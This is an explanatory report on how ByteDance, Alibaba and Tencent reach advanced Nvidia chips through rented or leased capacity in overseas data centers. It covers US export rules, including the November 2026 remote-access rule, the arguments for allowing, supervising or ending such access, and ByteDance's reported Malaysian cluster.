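# Advanced AI chips in overseas data centers of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

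## How Chinese companies use American AI chips outside China

US export controls bar Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, from shipping its Blackwell chips to Shanghai. But a Shanghai company's engineers in China can still use Blackwell chips in Malaysia by sending them programs and data over a network and receiving the results. For years the controls mostly governed where chips went and who bought them, and did little to restrict who used them. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) called this a central weakness. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this remote access, though data centers already providing it have 90 days to obtain a license.

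Much of the reporting concerns three companies. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao language models and the video generator Seedance. Alibaba, an online retailer that also runs China's best-known cloud business, makes Qwen. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes Hunyuan. All three can use some American chips in China. In August, TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each just received about 10,000 H200s, which belong to the older Hopper generation. All three companies have to go abroad to use the newer Blackwell chips.

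### Training, inference and why the chips must be linked

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training starts with roughly random weights. Accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic involved, run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. They then repeat the process with the next batch. During inference, which comes after training, the model answers users' requests and its weights stay fixed.

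Training a large AI model takes too much arithmetic for one chip. The work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. An Nvidia H100, which is a Hopper chip, can perform about 990 trillion of these a second on 16-bit numbers, and in practice a training run might get 40% of that. At that efficiency, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 800 years on one H100 and about a month on ten thousand.

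But the accelerators have to exchange data throughout that month. Each one handles part of the batch, and after every step they combine their corrections so that all of them continue from the same weights. A large model also doesn't fit in one accelerator's memory, so several chips hold pieces of it and pass intermediate results to each other. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. This is why a company that wants to train a large model looks for a big cluster with fast internal links. It is also why data centers house so many interconnected chips, tens of thousands according to *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

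Inference is easier than training to spread over many sites and weaker chips, because a single server, or a handful, can answer a request. This difference affects where Chinese companies put their work. A 2025 Financial Times report, published in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, described Alibaba and ByteDance training their latest language models in Southeast Asia while Chinese groups turned increasingly to domestic chips for inference. But the same companies also use Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China, and some training has to stay in China because they are not allowed to move private data out of the country, as when Alibaba customizes a model on a Chinese client's records.

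### Four arrangements

A company can use chips abroad in several ways, which differ in who holds the hardware. Here, "operator" means the company that owns or runs a data center and rents out its computing power.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign subsidiary buys chips | The Chinese group, through its subsidiary | The subsidiary or a contractor | The group |
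| The company leases whole servers | The operator | The operator maintains the machines; the company usually runs its own software on them | The company |
| The company rents computing power by contract | The operator, or a supplier behind it | The operator or that supplier | The company |
| The company places its own machines in another firm's building | The company | The company; the landlord provides space, power and cooling | The company |

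The usual example of a chip purchase by an overseas subsidiary is hypothetical. In May 2026, BIS, the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued guidance on such purchases. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, used a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia as an example to explain whom the guidance covered. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) quoted his remark, which is not evidence that Tencent made such a purchase.

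Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian operator, has leased servers with H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani says its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them.

Leasing servers differs only slightly from renting computing power, and the press uses the terms loosely. Roughly, a lease covers particular machines, while under a service contract the operator must supply an amount of computing power but has some freedom in how to do so. For example, the Japanese company Datasection agreed in July 2025 to buy 625 servers holding 5,000 Blackwell B200 chips for a planned data center in Osaka (Datasection, *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets*, 2025). Six days later it announced a service agreement, made through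 a partner called NowNaw Japan, with a customer it described only as one of the world's largest cloud providers (Datasection, *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order*, 2025). Press reports identify the customer as Tencent. The customer then asked for more capacity early, and Datasection provided it using servers owned by another company overseas (Datasection, 2026).

In co-location, a company places its own machines in someone else's building. Datasection, this time as the tenant, signed an agreement in October 2025 to use an Australian provider's facility for an AI data center project, according to its *Notice of Execution of Facility Use Agreement for AI Data Center* (2025). Co-location gives a Chinese company a building for its chips, but the company still has to buy them, and the purchase meets the same legal obstacle as a purchase by a subsidiary.

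### Licenses and the headquarters test

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular place or buyer. For advanced chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses the license. The requirement still applies after a chip has left the United States. A Singapore company that wants to resell a controlled Nvidia server to a Chinese buyer needs a BIS license, just as Nvidia would.

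US export rules count a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. A Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia is therefore Chinese, while Datasection is Japanese regardless of who its customers are. BIS introduced this headquarters test in late 2023 along with other measures against circumvention. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarizes the changes. The test also applies to Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

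Before November 2026, US export rules treated buying and renting chips very differently. A seller needed a license to sell to a Chinese company because that company would receive the chip itself. In a rental, the export was the shipment to the data center operator, so the need for a license depended on where the operator was located and headquartered. The operator then provided its Chinese customer with a service, for which BIS had no general license requirement. BIS could have set conditions on remote use in the licenses it granted for the chips, but Tan (2026) found in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that it had historically not used that power.

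The gap in export controls was even wider inside the United States. Tan points out that selling chips to a US company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. In an older report, The Information wrote that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from the American cloud company Oracle, and that Alibaba and Tencent were in talks with Nvidia about chips for US data centers they would run themselves.

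Tan called rentals "perfectly legal" in May 2026, and Nvidia's spokesman defended them, saying the rules allowed them by design. The government no longer fully shares that view. The November 2026 rule includes assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers these assertions contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For future deployments, the rule makes the license depend on whom the data center serves, and BIS (2026) says this brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

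The main dates are these:

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced chips to China, citing military modernization and surveillance, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts.
- 17 November 2023: The headquarters test takes effect.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
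- January 2026: A rule in the Federal Register (2026) obliges applicants for certain chip licenses to list remote users with Chinese headquarters.
- 31 May 2026: BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the headquarters test still applies.
- 19 November 2026: The rule on remote access takes effect.

### Two ways of counting chips

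US law measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for the fact that accelerators handle shorter numbers faster. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 either way. The November 2026 rule applies above a total of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

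Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as nearly 2.3 H100s. The 5,000 B200s that Datasection ordered equal about 11,400 H100-equivalents.

A conversion like this measures little beyond arithmetic speed. The H200 does the same arithmetic per second as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but it has more and faster memory, which matters a good deal for inference. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that Blackwell chips and H200s perform about equally on many inference tasks, but that Blackwell's advantage is up to five times on the inference tasks that suit it best and about 1.5 times in training clusters. No single ratio fits all of these uses, so a total in H100-equivalents is a rough guide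 to size.

### How good the evidence is

Most public information about these deployments comes from unnamed sources. The Financial Times based its account of offshore training on two people with direct knowledge of the matter, and Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to its questions. Such reporting is decent evidence that a practice exists but weaker evidence for an exact number of chips, and several articles may rely on the same source. Benzinga (2025), for instance, cites the Financial Times when it names Tencent as the user of Datasection's chips. Tom's Hardware reported that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms had bought "hundreds of thousands" of servers or chips (the article uses both terms), repeating a figure from a single unnamed source in the South China Morning Post. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) more cautiously reported the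 number as unclear.

Datasection's order for 5,000 B200s is about as reliable as anything reported in this field, because it appears in the filings of a company that is listed in Tokyo and answers to investors for what it discloses. The filings don't name the customer, though, which is what outsiders most want to know. Asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive replied "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The order is therefore more certain than the customer's identity, even when a news story reports both in the same sentence.

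Official statements are the best source for what a rule requires and when it takes effect. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story of 16 November, reported that the new rule took effect immediately, but the legal date was 19 November. An agency is a less neutral source on its own past conduct. A BIS spokesperson told reporters in May 2026 that the license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries had been in place since 2023 (Quartz, 2026), while press accounts of the same guidance described an opening that the Commerce Department itself had created a year earlier. Both may be right, since the requirement could have remained law while exporters came to believe that nobody was enforcing it.

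Other estimates come from models. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report drawing on the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign clouds at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These totals cover the whole country, and nobody has counted the chips behind them. Cloud providers do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers, so *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates only an upper and a lower bound. It starts with the computing power that the big American cloud companies own and subtracts what US laboratories rent.

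Chip counts also need to be labeled by status. Chips are "planned" if a company intends to install them, "contracted" if it has signed for them, and "installed" if they are in place. A status is "confirmed" if a company or government has stated it on the record. Reports on ByteDance's dealings with Aolani include both installed and planned chips. The H100 servers have reportedly been in use since early 2025, but the much larger Blackwell cluster was still planned when the Wall Street Journal described it.

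## The arguments for allowing, supervising or ending this access

BIS accepts public comments until 19 January 2027 on its November 2026 rule restricting these rentals, as Morrison Foerster notes. Its officials will judge license applications case by case, deciding which rentals to permit and on what terms. People who want to influence them hold roughly three views: the United States should let Chinese companies rent these chips, let them do so under supervision, or stop them. Hardly anyone holds one of these views without qualification. Nvidia, the best-known defender of the rentals, screens the operators it sells to, and the BIS rule restricts rentals but allows companies to apply for permission.

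### Allow it

In March 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use a large Blackwell cluster through a cloud operator in Malaysia, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the export rules allow such clouds "by design" and that the business would bring home tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The spokesperson added that export controls had already given China's market to foreign competitors and that America must not repeat the mistake "across all of Asia". Wccftech's version of the statement, in *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, includes the claim that winning these clouds "will decide the AI race". Commenting on Tencent's reported use of Datasection's chips, Nvidia said that "approved firms"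 run such clouds, according to Asianet Newsable.

Nvidia's statement makes claims about law, money and long-run influence. The legal claim had a good deal of support at the time. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, wanted to end the rentals, but in his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), he too described them as a gap in the controls that Washington had acknowledged for years and never addressed. "By design" is a stronger claim, because it implies that officials wanted the gap. Tan, who studied the question for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, thinks they may have. Even if they did, that is a weak argument for keeping the gap. BIS has since written a different rule, and the old one matters mainly to operators who signed contracts under it.

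A cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia does bring Nvidia a sale, but the United States gains only the difference between that sale and the next-best one. When other buyers are waiting for the same chips, a server that Nvidia doesn't ship to a Malaysian operator goes to somebody else at about the same price. Without these sales, Nvidia loses much business only if other buyers want fewer chips than it can supply.

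The argument about influence is that renting American chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, its software platform, and moving a large training system to chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, means rewriting and retesting much of it. A company that rents Blackwell chips has little reason to switch, so its engineers keep using American tools and Huawei loses a demanding customer whose orders and complaints would help it improve. If Washington ends the rentals, the company has to invest in Huawei's platform, and it will probably keep using what it has built even if Washington later allows rentals again. The argument holds only if companies rent American chips instead of using Chinese ones, and if their dependence is worth something to the United States.

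The first condition holds only in part. Chinese groups were moving inference to domestic chips even when they had Nvidia chips to train on. Beijing has also pressed its technology companies to adopt domestic chips, as Tan notes, regardless of what they can rent abroad. Feith goes further and argues that American restraint makes no difference. He notes that China came to dominate or supply itself in high-speed rail, solar power, batteries and electric vehicles, none of which faced comparable US controls. He thinks looser chip controls would "subsidize" its self-reliance instead of preventing it. His examples show that Beijing can build an industry without an embargo, but they don't rule out Nvidia's argument that an embargo pushes it harder.

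On the second condition, Feith asks which American companies benefit. If Alibaba trains Qwen on rented Nvidia chips and sells it, along with its own cloud services, to customers in Brazil or Indonesia, Nvidia gains a customer, but American model developers and cloud companies face a stronger competitor. Feith would therefore measure success across chips, clouds, models and applications together, so winning a large share of China's chip market could still be a net loss. Nvidia's best reply is that the competitor will exist anyway and might as well run on American hardware. The strength of that reply depends on how much worse Qwen would be without the rented chips.

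Operators have a commercial interest in allowing this access. Aolani, which leases servers to ByteDance, told the Wall Street Journal that it operated about $100 million worth of hardware, while the cluster planned for ByteDance would cost about $2.5 billion. One Chinese customer can account for most of the business of a company that size. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. Nvidia began to limit such business in November 2026, and *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) summed up the reaction of foreign cloud providers with the quotation "It will definitely hurt business".

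The host countries' governments could lose revenue too. Tan cites a forecast that the Southeast Asian data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030. He expects these governments to object on sovereignty grounds as well, because the United States would be deciding whom data centers in their countries may serve. He also warns that operators frustrated by American paperwork could turn to Chinese hardware, and that their countries might then move toward Chinese technical standards and data rules. He doesn't expect this soon, since Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to export.

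The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given host countries an incentive to cooperate and threatened penalties if they don't. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. They can keep building there because the new BIS license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls, according to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). These terms are unlikely to reassure a host government that already resents American reach.

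Nvidia itself had begun to restrict this access before the rule appeared. In July it more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia's sales staff and regional offices gave this instruction orally, and the company issued no document, according to *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (ServerNews, 2026). Jensen Huang, who was chief executive when Nvidia defended the rentals, resigned the week before BIS issued the rule, according to *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (CBS News, 2026).

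The retreat then sped up. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits. By 26 November, sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply operators that rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarized in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). ("Neoclouds" are young cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.) If the report is right, some sellers have gone further than BIS, whose rule doesn't restrict small rentals and lets operators apply for a license for large ones.

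### Supervise it

A government loses most of its control over a chip once it permits the sale. The buyer can resell the chip, move it or put it to a new use, and outsiders may not notice. A rented chip stays with the operator, who knows which account is using it, measures the use for billing, and can stop the service. In 2023, AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim drew on this difference to propose that US cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to develop frontier models. They pointed out that a government can limit rented computing power precisely and suspend it at any time.

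In May 2026, Tan set out the arguments for and against restrictions without siding with either, but his practical suggestions amount to supervision. If Congress extended the controls to cloud services, he would have operators start with strict identity checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates. The Entity List is the US government's list of foreign organizations that American exporters may supply only with a license. Customers would then be audited if their use passed a set amount of computing power. BIS could limit its own license reviews to clusters big enough to train frontier-scale models.

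His reasons are mostly practical. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that BIS already struggles to police shipments of hardware. Many foreign companies rent American cloud services for uses that few people in Washington worry about, such as video streaming or storage. A rule that covered all of them would be very expensive and lose a lot of goodwill, while adding little security.

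When BIS opened a route for exporting H200s to China in January 2026, it required the companies receiving the chips to check their customers and prevent unauthorized remote use. Applicants must also list remote Chinese users and have an independent laboratory confirm the chips' capabilities before they leave the United States, according to the Federal Register. BIS could apply similar conditions to a data center in Malaysia without writing another rule, since it now reviews rentals case by case.

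Supervising this access is difficult because operators can struggle to identify their customers and see the full extent of their computing. A Chinese company can rent through a shell company whose real owner is hard to trace, hide its location behind a virtual private network, or divide a large training job among several data centers so that each operator sees only a modest order. Tan raises all three possibilities. Slow links between sites make dividing a training job harder, but the possibility still makes a limit on each data center less reliable. In practice the operator would do the checking, and an operator that gets most of its revenue from one Chinese customer has little reason to check carefully.

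Knowing what the customer does with the chips is harder still. Cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor their customers' work, partly for privacy, though they have the technical means. But some of the distinctions that regulators want to draw depend on what that work is. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a user, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. This exemption could matter a lot for ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos. The same accelerators can choose videos for TikTok or train the next Doubao model, so somebody would have to establish which of these a given cluster was doing.

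The operator of a data center can cut off access to rented chips within minutes, but the US government cannot do so itself. BIS can threaten the operator with penalties or refuse it future chips. That threat is strong against a company that wants to keep growing with Nvidia hardware, but weaker against one that has all the servers it needs and a Chinese customer under contract for another five years. Switching off a cluster also does not undo the training it has already done. A customer that has copied the weights to Beijing keeps the model and loses only the means to train the next one in the same place. Supervision can therefore limit what a customer does from now on, but it works badly as a remedy after the fact.

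A second argument for supervision concerns timing. According to Tan, Washington can use a cloud cutoff as leverage only once, because Chinese companies would respond by building up other sources of computing power and would then have less to fear from a later threat. On this argument, the United States should wait to cut off access until Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. But waiting would weaken that leverage if Chinese companies used the time to become independent, and Tan reports that supporters of controls already see American leverage waning.

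Even Feith's testimony gives some support to the case for waiting. Relying on work by former State Department official Chris McGuire, he told senators that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If so, a cutoff in 2027 would hurt Chinese companies more than one in 2026, and the case for acting early depends on what those companies would train in the meantime.

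Some people also favor allowing the rentals so that the US government can monitor them. US law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so a Chinese developer that rents from one may reveal its progress. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question. It is probably small for the rentals discussed here, because most of the operators are not American. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centers in other countries because the US government can see less there.

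Supporters of supervision also have to choose a limit, and the existing and suggested ones differ enormously. A cluster at BIS's threshold of about 760 H100s would need roughly a year for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Tan's suggestion to review only frontier-scale clusters would allow clusters far above that threshold without a license. Nvidia's reported 49% limit applies to the share of an operator's accelerators rented to Chinese companies, regardless of how many it has. An operator with 100,000 accelerators could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and comply, while one with 2,000 could not rent them all to ByteDance. The Nvidia limit makes some sense as a way to keep operators from depending on Chinese customers, but it does very little to restrict what anyone can train.

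### End it

People who want to end the rentals argue that the controls are meant to limit access to computing power, which a company gets by renting a chip as well as by buying one. Feith says that "most of the strategic benefit flows to China" while the chip stays abroad. On this view, it makes no sense to refuse ByteDance a server in Beijing but let it use the same server in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted this reasoning in November, when it called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It wrote that advanced models could support work on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and that the rule would keep the chips from being used at the scale needed to train or run such models.

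Members of Congress had pressed for limits on this access for some time. Mike Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. He sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring these rentals under export law and has passed the House of Representatives. On 16 November 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the BIS rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he said. He added that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI, which is a broader aim than keeping chips away from the Chinese military.

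Feith gives evidence that computing power is where China is weakest. He grants that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a determined government, but cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only about 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He also notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek have publicly called the shortage of advanced chips a major constraint. If that is right, rentals relieve the one shortage that American policy is trying to create. However, the estimate covers only what Huawei makes, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, stockpiled or smuggled. It is therefore better evidence of how much they want to rent than of how much of their computing power comes from rentals.

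One objection to the military case for restricting access is that some military uses need the chips on site. Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples. But he also points out that remote access is more than enough to train frontier models and analyze intelligence, and a drone can run software trained on rented chips in Johor without being connected to them. The objection therefore rules out only some military uses.

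A better objection is that the headquarters test covers ByteDance, which is on neither the Entity List nor the separate US list of military end users, as Tom's Hardware noted in its report on the Malaysian cluster. Tan does provide good evidence that overseas cloud services attract the customers the US government worries about, counting at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state that have sought restricted American technology this way. Supporters of the test answer that the Chinese government expects private companies to share useful technology with the armed forces, a policy known as military-civil fusion, so a commercial model today can become a military one later. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every capable Chinese company and would justify a ban on almost any size of rental.

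Ending the rentals could also give the United States more bargaining power, according to the supporters whose case Tan lays out. The Trump administration has used its control over chip licenses to keep Chinese rare earth minerals flowing to American factories, and these supporters argue that a license for an H200 matters less to a Chinese company that can rent a better chip. Feith noted that China had received no H200s by April, and similarly suspected that some buyers might be holding out for Blackwell chips or already getting better chips by other routes. ByteDance and Tencent have reportedly received H200s since then, so access to better chips abroad didn't eliminate demand for licensed ones.

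The bargaining case also conflicts with the security case, because if remote access is as dangerous as BIS says, Washington shouldn't be trading chips for minerals. Beijing can bargain too. When the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted rare earth exports, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year.

Skeptics worry most that the demand will move elsewhere. Tan points out that a ban covering only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States instead, and he argues for dealing with both at once. Companies could also turn to smuggling. Feith cites an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, and a company that can no longer rent a chip in Malaysia will pay more for a smuggled one, which nobody can monitor or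 switch off. Feith wants to close all the routes together, and he asked the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act alongside a bill against smuggling and another on chipmaking equipment. His position is consistent, but it makes the benefit of ending rentals depend on how well Washington does several other difficult things. His clearest example of a successful control, the ban on selling China the most advanced lithography machines for making chips, worked because the United States could coordinate with one supplier country, the Netherlands, whereas rental involves many operators in many countries.

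### How Beijing sees the controls

Chinese officials have objected to the chip controls since they began in 2022. China's foreign and commerce ministries say that Washington stretches the concept of national security to hold back Chinese companies, and that it disrupts supply chains that other countries also depend on. From Beijing's perspective, the November rule goes further than earlier ones because it bars a Japanese or Malaysian company from serving a Chinese customer in the company's own country. American politicians make the complaint somewhat more credible when they say, as Moolenaar did, that the aim is to keep America's lead. A Chinese official could accept BIS's account of the military risks and still conclude that commercial rivalry is part of the motive.

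Washington answers that the same models serve both commercial and military purposes, so it can't slow China's military use of AI without also slowing commercial use. China has also used export controls for leverage, as it did with rare earths. Beijing doesn't want its companies to depend on American chips, whether rented or bought, and it began promoting domestic chips well before any US restrictions. It could therefore condemn a cutoff while also using it to promote domestic chips.

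### Where the positions part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much commercial loss a given gain in security is worth, but much of it is about facts. Five factual questions matter most.

1. **How large is the access?** Tan illustrates the doubts with INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If most renters are that size, a full ban looks excessive. The deals that reporters attribute to ByteDance and Tencent are several times larger.
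2. **What can it train?** Tan thinks 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Supervision limited to frontier-scale clusters is sensible only if the smaller ones really can't produce dangerous models.
3. **Was it lawful?** Nvidia and the operators say that they followed the rules as written. BIS now takes a less generous view of some earlier deployments, and the answer affects who might face penalties and how far operators can trust the next set of rules.
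4. **Who controls the resulting models?** If the weights stay in a data center abroad, a government with influence over the operator has some hold on the model. If the company can copy them to China or publish them, that hold ends when the training does.
5. **What does a cutoff achieve?** Feith expects it to preserve an American lead, because Huawei can't fill the gap. Nvidia expects it to hand customers to Huawei. Both could be right over different periods, with a shortage in the first years and a stronger Huawei later.

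## ByteDance in Malaysia and Indonesia

Much of what outsiders know about ByteDance's AI chips in Southeast Asia comes from one Wall Street Journal report of 12 March 2026. Citing people familiar with the matter, the newspaper described a plan to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. Aolani Cloud, which already leased older servers to ByteDance, would own and run them. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and ByteDance, Aolani and Nvidia did not immediately respond to its questions, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aolani and Nvidia did comment elsewhere or later, and their comments support part of the report.

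### Aolani and the servers it already leased

A group of investors set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder. One of them was K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture capital firm. Press accounts name no other investor and give no ownership shares. These missing details matter because the headquarters test would have required Nvidia to get a license to sell to Aolani if the Cayman company had a Chinese parent. Nobody has reported such a parent, and Aolani has its own headquarters in Singapore.

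Aolani is a tier-1 cloud partner of Nvidia, which gives it Nvidia's certification and early access to new accelerators. Tom's Hardware notes that this status is commercial and does not replace an export license. In March 2026, however, Nvidia typically needed no license to ship such chips to Malaysia. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the company's field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before it can receive products from Nvidia or a server maker.

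Aolani has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and they are the only part of the arrangement that reporters describe as running. Nobody has published how many there are, but Aolani told the Journal that it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware in total. If a server with eight H100s costs about $300,000, that sum would buy some 2,700 chips. This is a rough upper limit for ByteDance, since Aolani may have rented some of them to other customers. Tom's Hardware guesses that ByteDance used these servers to test the arrangement before committing to something larger. That is plausible, though the only evidence is the order of events.

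### How 500 systems become 36,000 chips

Aolani planned to buy about 500 "Blackwell computing systems" from Aivres, a company that assembles servers around Nvidia chips. The Reuters summary gives both this number and the 36,000 chips but doesn't explain how they relate. Each system is probably an NVL72, a cabinet-sized machine with 72 Blackwell chips linked so closely that software can treat them almost as one large accelerator. Five hundred of these would contain 36,000 chips, while 500 ordinary eight-chip servers would contain only 4,000.

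This is a fairly safe inference. Tom's Hardware identifies the systems as GB200 NVL72 racks, and Aivres had already sold the same kind of rack to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Indosat bought 32 racks with 2,304 chips for about $100 million, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly used those chips, and Aivres had lined it up as the user before Indosat bought the racks. Nobody has reported whether Aivres also brought Aolani and ByteDance together.

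The cost is harder to reconcile. At Indosat's price of roughly $3.1 million a rack, 500 racks would cost less than $1.6 billion, but the Journal's sources put Aolani's hardware at more than $2.5 billion, or more than $5 million a rack. The large amount of networking and storage equipment that a cluster of this size needs may account for much of the difference. Prices may also have risen, or Aolani may have wanted a newer chip.

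Some reports mention a newer chip, the B300, which Nvidia also calls Blackwell Ultra. *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Tanna and Christy, 2026), a Reuters story, refers to B200s, but a website that republished it put "B300" in the line under the headline, which looks like an editing mistake. The rack arithmetic doesn't show which chip was planned, because Nvidia builds 72-chip racks with either model. The evidence better supports B200s for the plan as it stood in March, since every detailed retelling of the Journal's report mentions that chip. Aolani has since announced orders for Blackwell Ultra, so the chips that arrive may be B300s.

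Press accounts also disagree about how far the deal had progressed. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* identifies ByteDance as the buyer, although Aolani would own the hardware. The word "deploys" in w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) suggests that the chips were already being installed. Both articles rest on the Journal's report, which Reuters summarized with the condition "if the plan goes through". The furthest step on record is that somebody had reportedly made initial payments. This puts the cluster past the idea stage, but it doesn't show that Aolani had a binding contract for all 500 racks.

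The source of the funding is also unclear, according to Tom's Hardware. Aolani had $100 million of hardware and was planning to add 25 times as much, which it could hardly have paid for from its own revenue. ByteDance might have paid in advance, or lenders might have financed the racks against a long lease. If ByteDance did pay up front, Aolani would still hold title to the chips but would have little independence from its customer.

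### What Aolani and Nvidia said

Aolani said that customers have no claim over the chips and that it "adheres fully to all applicable export control regulations". According to Engadget, it also told Reuters that ByteDance would be one of many customers in Asia and elsewhere. This acknowledgment of ByteDance as a customer is the closest thing to an official confirmation, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 36,000 chips. Nvidia's defense of such clouds doesn't mention the size of the order.

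The claim about many customers has some support. In September Aolani (2026) announced that it would supply computing power to FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for businesses such as LG, but did not give the number of chips. An operator can also have many customers and still depend on one for most of its revenue. Nscale, a British operator, is a close parallel. It rents more than 2,000 B200s in Norway to Spring (SG), a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to a company filing reported by Morales (2026) in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. Aolani has published no such breakdown. With 36,000 chips for ByteDance added to the hardware it had in March, its dependence would probably have been greater.

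### What ByteDance wants the chips for

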